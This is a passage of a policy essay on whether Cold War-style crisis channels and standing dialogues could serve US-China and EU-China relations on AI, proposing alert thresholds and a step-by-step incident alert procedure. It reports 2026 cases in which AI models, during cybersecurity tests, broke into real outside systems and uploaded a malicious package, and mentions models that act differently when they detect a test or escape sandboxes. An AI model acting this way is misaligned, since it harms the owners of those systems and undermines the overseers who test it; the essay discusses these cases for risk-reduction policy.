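If a line failed once a year on average and operators tested it annually, it would have an undetected fault about 37 per cent of the time. Weekly tests would cut this to about 1 per cent, and tests every two hours would cut it to about one hour a year.

Routine notices also give the staff practice. An officer who translates and forwards several messages a day knows which agency to call at three in the morning. The sender doesn't need a minister's approval for each notice, because the two governments have already agreed on the form of the notices. For Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the only requirements are that someone picks up the message and passes it to the right agencies, and does both quickly.

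They support the argument with an incident from January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the officers who watched for incoming missiles. Russian forces went on high alert, and for several minutes President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered activating the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian centre, which belonged to the defence ministry, would have reached the right people.

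They are probably right, but that is mainly a reason to send messages to the right office. A direct line from Norway to the Russian defence ministry might have been enough even if nobody had used it for a year. In 2001 Moscow might also have understood the American alert without a message, since Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush and offer help. The leaders' line worked in June 1967 after four years of carrying little more than test messages, such as baseball scores and Russian prose. Frequent tests seem to be enough to keep the equipment working, but real notices, unlike tests, also give practice to the offices that have to act on a message. As Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest, researchers could measure this by timing how long each centre takes to translate and forward its notices.

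The centres have also outlasted most other contact between the two governments. Russia sent 891 notices under New START in 2022, when the treaty's commission was already idle. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, American officials expected Russian notices to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. Duty officers on both sides still tested the line and sent notices of missile launches. The routine notices did not prevent the suspension, but the staff and equipment remained in place.

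### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries since 2008. The military link has apparently helped at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart, according to Ruhl.

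On other occasions American officials could not get through, though no equipment had failed. After the aircraft collision near Hainan Island in April 2001, when the military link did not yet exist, American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian research balloon that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused.

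The Chinese defence ministry explained in 2023 that the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation because they had shot down the balloon. Later that year, in a paper for a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China argued that preventing crises should come before controlling them, and criticised countries that create crises and then call for lower nuclear risks. This fits Beijing's reluctance to make American surveillance flights safer.

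A simpler explanation probably fits 2001 better. An official who answers before the leadership has decided what to say can only say he has no instructions, and may get into trouble for saying anything else. Gottemoeller and Zhukov similarly describe the Chinese government as unused to routine communication without constant supervision from above. But China has some experience with military notices. In the 1990s it agreed to exchange data on forces near its borders with Russia and three Central Asian states, and it has an agreement with Russia on giving notice of missile launches.

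A minister who takes a call after an incident appears to make a concession. Beijing might therefore find it easier to answer AI alerts if they went to an office that also received ordinary notices, where a duty officer could confirm receipt without conceding anything.

### The military working group and its missing memorandum

The American and Chinese militaries discuss how to use their crisis lines at the annual meetings of the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. The group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, from the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese side. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed that practical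 communication measures were important and discussed additional channels. According to Global Times (2026), the Chinese defence ministry said they had discussed how to carry out the two presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation.

In September the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). They set no deadline, so neither side can accuse the other of missing one. Neither side's account of the November meeting mentions the memorandum, and neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December.

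The memorandum would matter for AI if it covered autonomous weapons. Ruhl imagines an American drone that loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, and American officers who must tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. That message should go over a line between commanders, who can order ships and aircraft to keep away. Computer security staff should handle a case such as a company's model inside a hospital network. The two governments should decide in advance which channel handles which case, or a message could reach the wrong ministry, as Norway's did.

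### What the AI channel still needs

In September, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). As of 17 November, the threshold was still undefined, and neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The EconoTimes article cites Christopher LaRoche's earlier warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident in the other for an attack.

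"National security event" is a poor threshold for alerts, because each government decides for itself what threatens its security and may take days to decide. Facts that a duty officer can establish quickly would work better. For example, the two sides could require an alert whenever a model enters a computer system in the other country without permission, or releases software that could spread there. They could also require one when a model above an agreed level of hacking ability is stolen, or when a developer can no longer stop a model that is connected to the internet.

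A broad threshold would produce many false alarms. Suppose that American companies report 1,000 incidents a year to their government and that ten of them endanger Chinese systems. A broad threshold might catch nine of the ten but also pass on 5 per cent of the harmless reports, about 50, so that only about 15 per cent of the alerts concerned dangerous incidents. A strict threshold might pass on just five harmless reports, raising that share to more than half, but catch only six of the ten dangerous incidents.

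The two sides could avoid this choice by using two grades of message. A broad rule would govern ordinary notices, which could wait until morning, and a strict one would govern urgent alerts. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose something similar for the five main nuclear powers, with a special notice that the system would flag at once. Ordinary notices would also give the AI channel the daily traffic it would otherwise lack. They could cover new malicious software built with AI, or planned tests of hacking ability that might accidentally reach foreign networks. Ruhl also suggests giving notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, though both governments would probably find that much harder to accept.

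The channel also needs staff at night. The Treasury negotiated it, but the State Department's centre already has the watch officers, backup sites and message formats. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists the centre's working languages as English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian, but not Chinese, though by 2023 the staff were experimenting with machine translation. The centre's officers would also need a computer security team on call. China could use its national computer emergency response centre, which already handles reports of cyberattacks, if its staff were allowed to answer without asking the leadership first.

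### One alert, step by step

The 2026 test incidents show what the sender of such an alert might have to explain. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly ignored evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models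 had entered other companies' systems.

In one of Anthropic's cases, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, a website where programmers download ready-made code. Suppose this happened again after the AI channel opened, and a Chinese power company installed the package. The deadlines in the table are only suggestions.

| Time | Step | What the message contains |
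|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The American company stops the test and disconnects the model | No message yet |
| Within 2 hours | The company calls the American duty office and asks the repository to remove the package | Name of the package, time of upload, what it does |
| Within 3 hours | The American duty office sends an alert | The same facts, how to remove the package, time of the next message |
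| 30 minutes after the alert | The Chinese duty office confirms receipt | No comment on the cause |
| Within 12 hours | The Americans send an update | Corrections, and any record of downloads in China |
| Within 3 days | The Chinese reply | Whether the instructions worked, and further questions |
| Within 30 days | The Americans send a final report | The cause, and what the company has changed |

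The alert could be short. It might state that an AI model had uploaded the package during a company's security test, that the company had stopped the test, and that as far as Washington knew no government agency had taken part. It would then explain how to find and remove the package. The American officer should not wait to learn why the test went wrong, because the Chinese power company needs to remove the package whatever the reason.

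Officials might skip the final report once the danger had passed. In June 1967 Johnson complained over the hotline that Soviet newspapers had accused American aircraft of taking part in the Six-Day War. Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, found the charge was false and dropped it from the press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats went on rebutting the charge. After an AI incident, Chinese officials would keep guessing about the cause unless someone told them what the company had found.

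At the next regular dialogue session, specialists could compare the actual times with the deadlines and decide whether the case had deserved an urgent alert.

### Doubts about who did it and who is to blame

Chinese investigators might not believe the American explanation. A failed test, a criminal gang and an American intelligence agency could all leave similar traces on a network, and an agency that had been caught might well claim it was only a test. An alert is more believable if it arrives before the Chinese have noticed anything, because spies do not usually reveal an operation that nobody has discovered. Exact times and internet addresses that the Chinese can compare with their own records also help. If the Chinese notice the intrusion first, they should be able to ask through the channel whether an American model is responsible. The Americans would then have to reply by a set deadline,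 even if only to say they did not know yet.

Secrecy is less of a problem for the malicious package, because anyone could already download it. It would be a bigger problem if the model had used an unrepaired flaw in common software. The company should report such a flaw only to the software's maker, but the alert could still specify which server the Chinese should disconnect. China would also have secrets to protect. The rules should not require it to list the networks that had installed the package, because the list would show American intelligence where China's defences were weak.

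Companies and governments will also hesitate to send a message that looks like a confession. The American message of 11 September 2001 is a good model, because in it the United States reported a fact and ruled out the most dangerous interpretation without apologising. The two governments could agree that an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility, and that neither will publish it while the incident continues. This agreement would not stop the power company from suing, and it would be hard to keep in a tense week, when either government could gain from a leak.

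Finally, the duty office can report only the incidents it hears about. In the 2026 cases, the first people who could have known were the companies' own engineers, and a misconfigured test can mislead them too. Regular meetings would need domestic reporting rules, and these could also serve the channel if they required companies to call the duty office within a few hours and gave some protection from penalties to those that called promptly. Both governments could also require companies to monitor all traffic leaving a test network, so that someone would notice if a supposedly simulated test was reaching real systems.

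Company reports would still not cover models that hackers download and run on their own computers. In those cases the victim or a security firm would usually find out first, so the duty office would have to take their calls too. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that American officials also wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Engineers in direct contact could probably stop a malicious program faster than two government offices. But they could not assure a foreign government that the intrusion was not an attack, so the official alert would still have to follow.

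## Whether the meetings themselves made the difference

The case for copying the Cold War bodies depends on four claims:

1. American and Soviet conduct improved in specific ways.
2. The meetings helped to cause the improvement.
3. They did so through features that other governments can copy, such as a fixed date or a procedure for questions.
4. AI is similar enough to missiles and warships for the same features to work.

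There is good evidence that both countries' conduct improved. They dismantled launchers and uncovered silos, and their pilots changed how they approached each other. It is harder to show that the meetings caused these changes. A government that agrees to meet a rival regularly probably already wants calmer relations, and might behave better even without the meetings.

### Why governments keep their agreements

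The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments usually break agreements without meaning to. They say most apparent breaches occur because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the promised change takes a long time. Officials also tend to follow a treaty out of routine, because they cannot keep recalculating its costs and benefits. If this is right, discussion is at its most useful, and the best response to an odd-looking launcher is to let specialists explain it. Chayes and Chayes thought that every alleged Soviet violation of an arms control treaty was open to dispute, except the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

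They also describe governments testing each other. The ABM Treaty required certain Soviet radars to be on the country's periphery, but the Soviets built some as far as 400 kilometres inside the border. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. If those observers were right, the United States might have prevented that violation by asking early on about the previous radars, whose legality was doubtful.

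Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove how often states comply. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assume states generally mean to comply, because this assumption helps people who design treaties.

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that even a high rate of compliance would prove little, because governments choose treaties they expect to keep. They imagine a school board member who compares school concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other's, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that orchestras with less practice choose easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore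 ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway.

Deeper treaties need stronger punishments. In a simplified version of their model, a government can gain G by cheating once, after which the other side withdraws its cooperation for n rounds. Each of those rounds costs the cheater L. If a government values each round δ times as much as the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

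G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Downs and colleagues give an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and the discount factor, δ, is 0.95. Two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. But as the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the treaty, so even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

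By this standard, the SALT agreements were shallow. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviets finish those they had started. SALT II would have allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither government had much reason to cheat on such terms, which may be why the SCC could settle so many questions about nets, shelters and late paperwork.

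The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its members, and several navies broke it. Some of its terms were vague, but its tonnage limits were clear. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

The late Cold War treaties are a problem for this account. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and START cut warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties changed less than they appear to have, because the Soviet system that had built the missiles was disappearing. This is plausible for START, signed in 1991, but less so for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987. But the INF Treaty also let each side station inspectors on the other's territory, so its success is not good evidence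 that meetings alone made the difference.

Both accounts can be partly right. Specialists can clear up a misunderstanding by talking, and a government will usually make an easy correction if someone asks. Neither talking nor asking is likely to hold a government to a promise it badly wants to break. The AI dialogue of 2026 requires very little of its participants, so meetings may be enough for it, but a limit on how powerful a model may be would need something stronger.

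A rule against oil pollution, which Downs and colleagues also describe, suggests what that might be. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but the ships discharged three to thirty times the limit. From 1978 the rules instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for these and detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Nearly every owner complied. Governments could similarly refuse to let a company sell an AI model without a test certificate, though this would not stop people from downloading a free model.

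### The commission before and after 1981

The SCC kept its rules, its privacy and its two sessions a year after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. In the 1970s most questions raised there had led to an explanation or a correction, but the later dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar went unresolved for six years. The commission's design was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the change and was not enough by itself to produce corrections.

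Good relations may not fully explain the commission's better results in the 1970s. The disputes were different too, and Moscow might have refused to give up an expensive radar even when relations were better. Some of the contrast may also come from the reporting, because most of the evidence is from American officials whose aims had changed. President Jimmy Carter's officials were defending SALT II, while Reagan's were accusing the Soviets of cheating. Nor can anyone observe how the SALT agreements would have fared without a commission.

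In 1983 and 1984, Soviet and American admirals were still discussing each other's conduct productively, while the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) made no progress on the Krasnoyarsk radar. Relations between the two governments were equally bad for both forums, so they cannot explain the difference. The naval rules required a captain to keep his distance, whereas the ABM Treaty required Moscow to abandon a radar it had spent years building. Downs and colleagues would expect better compliance with the less demanding obligation.

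The most persuasive evidence that raising questions with the other side made a difference comes from officials who explained their own side's concessions, as the Americans did about their silo shelters and fighter pilots. But a Soviet diplomat could have delivered either complaint at an embassy, so these cases are better evidence for having a procedure for questions than for meeting on a fixed date.

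Later governments used much of the same design for the MMCA and New START's commission, with worse results. Governments can easily copy a meeting schedule, but not the Soviet naval officers' own reasons for wanting the original meetings to continue.

### The ambassadors' talks of 1955 to 1970

The earlier talks between American and Chinese ambassadors may be a closer precedent for the US-China AI dialogue than the SCC or the naval reviews, because the AI dialogue has almost no agreement to carry out. The ambassadors met 136 times from August 1955 to February 1970, first in Geneva and later in Warsaw, although their countries had no diplomatic relations.

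The talks grew out of a crisis over Taiwan, where the Chinese Nationalists had set up their government after losing the civil war. Each side also held people the other wanted back. China had imprisoned about 40 Americans, and the United States was preventing roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students from leaving, according to the Wilson Center. Within six weeks, Ambassadors U. Alexis Johnson and Wang Bingnan agreed on an announcement that civilians on both sides were entitled to go home "expeditiously".

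Washington and Beijing never reached another agreement. Washington wanted both countries to renounce force, including over Taiwan, which Beijing considered an internal matter. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks*, Washington turned down Beijing's proposals for exchanges of journalists and cultural contacts. The two sides even argued about the announcement. Time reported in 1956, after 55 meetings, that Johnson usually began by asking about the remaining American prisoners. Wang would answer that China would release them in accordance with "legal processes", which meant after a trial. Repeated discussion did not remove this ambiguity, which is of the kind Chayes and Chayes describe.

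According to Johnson, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him to keep the talks going as long as possible. Historians at the US State Department write that by 1957 the talks had become repetitive and the ambassadors were meeting once a month instead of two or three times a week. Washington then moved Johnson to another post and tried to replace him with someone of lower rank. Beijing refused, and the talks stopped in December 1957.

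In August 1958 Chinese forces began shelling the Nationalist-held islands of Kinmen. The ambassadors resumed their talks in Warsaw that September, and The Diplomat's *Back to Diplomacy* (2022) credits the talks with helping to prevent a direct clash. Washington had already named a new ambassador in July, which makes it less likely that the gap in the talks led to the shelling.

The channel's clearest success came four years later. In June 1962 China moved many troops to the coast opposite Taiwan. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, had been asking for American help to return to the mainland. Some American analysts feared that China was about to attack the offshore islands, while others thought it was preparing to defend itself. Wang asked for a special session, and on 23 June Ambassador John Cabot told him that the United States did not intend to support a Nationalist attack under existing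 circumstances. Chiang was also obliged not to attack without American consent.

Cabot's message also reached the Communist side by other routes. The evening before, the American diplomat Averell Harriman had told the Soviet ambassador the same thing over a drink, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Four days after the Warsaw session, Kennedy said publicly that the American commitment to Taiwan was defensive. Beijing would probably have learned the American position without the talks. But Foreign Minister Chen Yi told British diplomats that he appreciated the assurance, and tensions eased. An official statement made directly to Wang was also harder for Washington to disown than a remark to a Soviet diplomat.

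Wang could then hold the Americans to this specific assurance, although the two countries still had no treaty on the subject. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* records that at the 116th meeting, in August 1963, he complained about Nationalist commando raids, reminded Cabot of the assurance and said that Beijing held Washington responsible for Chiang's acts.

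Neither side wanted the blame for ending the talks. When the embassy in Warsaw wondered whether Wang might walk out, officials in Washington expected him to stay, because leaving would give the United States a propaganda advantage, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Poland* (1964). Wang said that year that the two governments "understood each other quite well". The Chinese foreign ministry later gave a less favorable account, in which the talks "served only as a channel" for contact and an exchange of views.

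Governments can evidently pass a useful message through a forum even if they have no agreement and do not recognise each other. But without an agreement, officials have much less to correct or enforce. The ambassadors' early success was on prisoners and students, whom both sides could count and send home without changing their policies on Taiwan.

### The cyber working group and the 2015 commitment

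The United States and China set up a working group on cybersecurity in 2013, which Washington saw as a diplomatic coup, according to Pennington's *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking into American companies to steal trade secrets. They were its first charges against hackers who worked for a state and part of an effort to establish a rule against commercial spying, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* explains. Beijing suspended the group the same day, blaming an American "lack of sincerity", according to China Daily's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US to protest cyber theft* (2014).

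In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama nevertheless agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which was to meet twice a year. In the weeks before the agreement, American officials had disclosed that they were preparing sanctions, and Beijing had sent a senior security official to Washington for urgent talks.

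The timing makes it less likely that the working group produced the commitment. The two governments made it while the group was suspended and one of them was threatening the other, as Downs and colleagues might expect. The group may have helped earlier by explaining how Washington distinguished commercial theft from ordinary spying, but there seems to be no public evidence that it did.

The commitment's effect is also uncertain. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had been declining since mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents' agreement. The indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military may have contributed to the decline. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

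For the AI dialogue, the suspension of 2014 is the more worrying precedent. The group dealt with hacking, and Beijing suspended it over a dispute about hacking. Separating the talks from trade or Taiwan would not help in such a case. An American indictment over stolen model weights could lead Beijing to suspend the AI dialogue too.

### How AI differs from missiles and warships

American and Soviet forces were roughly equal by the early 1970s, so neither government expected that building more missiles would protect it from the other's. The gap between American and Chinese AI is narrow, but its size depends on the measure.

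China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, had compared the two countries' best models by benchmark scores. Bloomberg put the Chinese models 15 per cent behind early in 2026, 9 per cent behind in May and about 3 per cent behind after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in September. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI (October 2026) put open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind in hacking.

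None of these figures covers unreleased models. A benchmark gap can also shrink simply because the best models are close to a perfect score. Each government can therefore choose a measure that suits it. In September, *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, still described the United States as well ahead in both hardware and software. As long as American officials believe this, they have less reason than their predecessors in 1972 to accept equal limits.

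If Chinese models trail American ones by about three months and the delegations meet twice a year, Chinese companies could match the best American model available at one meeting well before the next. A list of dangerous models would be out of date almost immediately, whereas a count of missile silos stayed accurate for months.

| Condition | United States and Soviet Union, 1970s | United States and China, late 2026 |
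|---|---|---|
| Balance of strength | Roughly equal, in weapons both could count | Close on public benchmarks; unknown for unreleased models |
| Speed | Silos and radars took months or years to build | Leading companies release new models several times a year |
| Counting | Satellites could photograph launchers | Anyone can copy a published model, and nobody can count the copies |
| Ownership | The two states owned the weapons | Private companies develop most frontier models |
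| Fear of accident | Both feared a war that neither had chosen | Both have expressed concern, but see the risks differently |

The difference in ownership fits one of the causes of non-compliance that Chayes and Chayes describe. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is easy for a government to carry out, because only governments test nuclear weapons. An agreement to cut air pollution also binds governments, but it works only if they can make power companies and drivers change what they do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. An agreement on AI would be more like the one on air pollution, and a government could break it without intending to. Questions at regular meetings might therefore help more than they did with missiles.

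Soviet and American officers had also learned from experience to fear accidents. Men had died in encounters at sea and in the air before the two navies agreed on rules, and the Cuban missile crisis came before the hotline. The test incidents of 2026 have been much less serious. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings Institution event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. According to China Daily, he said "the short answer is no", because the countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

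Lewis's reasons count heavily against a treaty that limits models, but much less against meetings. Governments can compare their fears without first agreeing on them, and the ambassadors in Warsaw were useful in 1962 even though they had no limits to discuss. The older cases are therefore a good enough guide to some features of AI talks and a poor guide to others. Governments can alert each other to a runaway program without parity or a count of weapons, but to check whether a government has kept to a limit, they need something both sides can count or measure.

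### The dispute over whether to talk

Opponents of AI talks mainly fear that China would learn more than it gave. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought the talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Some supporters want talks because the United States could use them to learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She added that Washington needed contact to understand China's vulnerabilities, and even to exploit them.

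Chu's argument is a poor one to make in public, because a Chinese official who reads it has good reason to say as little as possible. Both sides will gather intelligence at any meeting, as the Americans and Soviets did. The practical answer is to decide beforehand what the delegates may discuss. Companies can also refuse requests, as Anthropic did when it did not let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

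A second worry is that talks would give China time. Harding cites an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry with all the computing power it needs. If Washington put off export controls to protect the talks, China would gain part of that time while giving up little. Dulles's instructions to Johnson show that governments sometimes hold talks in order to delay. But the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit in November, so the dialogue has not yet stopped Washington from acting.

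Either government could also use the talks as leverage by threatening to stop them. Beijing did this in 2014, but Washington did not withdraw the indictments, and a year later Xi agreed to the commitment on trade secrets. Such a threat works only against a government that values the meetings more than what it would have to give up. American officials would weaken their position by presenting the dialogue as a great achievement, because they would then find it harder to let it lapse.

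False reassurance is the most serious danger. Harding argues that Washington should define stability as an absence of Chinese coercion, "not merely the continuation of leader-level dialogue", and should judge summits by what China then does. He doubts that guardrails would restrain Beijing if nobody could verify or enforce them. He is probably right about promises to limit AI. But a government that receives an alert about a program can search its own networks for it. A government can also keep up its defences while it talks, as the United States did by photographing Soviet silos between sessions of the SCC. The danger is greater with AI because a government may have nothing like those photographs to check a reassuring answer against.

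Supporters of talks generally make modest claims for them. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that there should be "some baseline relationship" between the two most powerful countries, though he wanted to see the details. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, also favoured a dialogue, to settle what the limits would be. Neither explained what the talks would change, and a sceptic could agree with Kim but argue that the two countries' embassies already provide a baseline relationship.

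At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Specialists could compare how they test for loss of control, how they deal with models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how they build sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during testing. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, because an engineer who learns of a flaw in a sandbox can check for it and repair it at home, whatever the other country does.

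Americans would benefit from better Chinese sandboxes because a model that escapes from a Chinese test could end up in American networks, though safer testing would also help a rival develop powerful models faster. Scientists could exchange much of the knowledge about safer testing unofficially, but Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an official dialogue was still necessary because it showed Chinese participants that they had a "green light from the top". He suggested that the governments start with "selective sharing", including discussions of incidents that are already public, instead of first negotiating what each must disclose.

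The political scientist Steven Goldstein, quoted in The Diplomat, found an unintended benefit in the ambassadors' talks. The State Department had to write instructions before each meeting, so its officials spent much time trying to understand Chinese policy and looking for new ways to deal with Beijing. American agencies preparing for an AI session would similarly have to agree on which incidents to report and what to ask. They could do that without a meeting, but scheduling one would give them a deadline.

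## What a standing EU-China dialogue on AI could do

The European Union (EU) and China discussed AI at a government meeting in September 2020, more than three years before American and Chinese officials first met on the subject in Geneva. However, the main EU-China forum for digital matters appears to have met only once since then, in September 2023, and neither side seems to have announced a separate dialogue on AI or a channel for AI incidents.

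### Many meetings, few of them about AI

That forum is the High-level Digital Dialogue. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and Vice Premier Liu He led the first round online. They discussed AI, technical standards, product safety and digital taxes, according to the European Commission's *EU-China*. The second round took place in Beijing on 18 September 2023, shortly after the EU announced an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars, according to VOA's *China and EU Hold Talks on AI, Cross-Border Data Flow* (2023).

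Vera Jourova, who led the European side in Beijing, spoke about extreme risks from AI's rapid growth. She also raised a UN report on the use of AI to violate human rights in Xinjiang, according to ANSA (2023). The two sides agreed to resume an older dialogue on information technology, according to IAPP's *EU, China discuss AI more during digital dialogue* (2023). They seem only to have exchanged views on AI itself.

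Summits have added little. EU and Chinese leaders met in Beijing on 24 July 2025 for one day instead of the planned two. According to The Irish Times' *Brussels and Beijing talk trade and Ukraine, but deliver few concrete results* (2025), the meeting's main value was that it happened at all. PISM's *EU-China Summit in Beijing* reports that each side published its own account and that their only joint statement was on climate. There seems to be no public record of a summit in 2026.

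| Forum | Meetings so far | Latest confirmed meeting | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Digital Dialogue | 2 | September 2023 | On the agenda both times |
| Leaders' summit | 25 | July 2025 | No joint text on AI |
| Security and defence consultations | 15 | March 2026 | Not in the EU's account |
| Human rights dialogue | 40 | June 2025 | Not its main subject |
| Round Table of two advisory councils | 21 | September 2026 | Called for cooperation on AI, but cannot commit governments |

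The annual security and defence consultations have continued despite a bitter disagreement over Ukraine. A director from the EU's diplomatic service and a Chinese major general chaired the latest round, according to EEAS's *Security and Defence* (2026). The Digital Dialogue can meet only when a vice premier and a Commission vice-president are both free, which may be one reason it has met so rarely. The two sides also set up a cyber taskforce in 2012, which would be a natural place to discuss hacking by AI models.

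Trade officials have been busier. In June 2026 the two sides agreed on a trade and investment mechanism with four working groups and planned a ministerial meeting for October (Ng, *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, 2026). China's commerce ministry also reported progress in a dialogue on export controls (China Daily, *China-EU talks yield progress in Brussels*, 2026). An AI group could use these trade channels, but it would then depend on trade relations, as the US-China dialogue does.

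### A regulator without an army

The EU has no armed forces. Its 27 member states command their own ships, aircraft and, in France's case, nuclear weapons, and remain responsible for national security. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also does not cover systems used only for military purposes. An EU delegation therefore could not promise that a human would approve every major military operation.

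Authority over civilian AI is divided too. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that develop general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce many of the other rules. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A Chinese official could take a question about a frontier model to the AI Office, but would probably have to ask the Polish authorities about an AI system in a Polish hospital.

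Europe is also not China's main rival in frontier models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) describes it as the referee in a contest between American and Chinese companies. EU leaders talked a good deal about catching up when they held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026. The Commission is planning seven very large computing centres and expects to raise about 30 billion euros for them, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The American fear that talks would give away a technological lead therefore matters less in Brussels.

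But Europeans depend on models built elsewhere, and in June 2026 they learned how quickly they could lose access to them. Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Commerce Department, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Washington later withdrew the order. According to an article that August on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the episode pushed European companies towards Chinese models they could download and run on their own machines. The German company Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into some of its software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent by moving to a DeepSeek model.

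The EU therefore has a practical reason to find out how Chinese models behave. But the more European companies rely on these models, the harder it would be for the Commission to restrict one.

### Questions that a company has to answer

The AI Act applies to companies outside Europe if they offer their models there. It puts the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Commission's guidance lists four such risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

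As adopted in 2024, the law presumes a systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The number of operations C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

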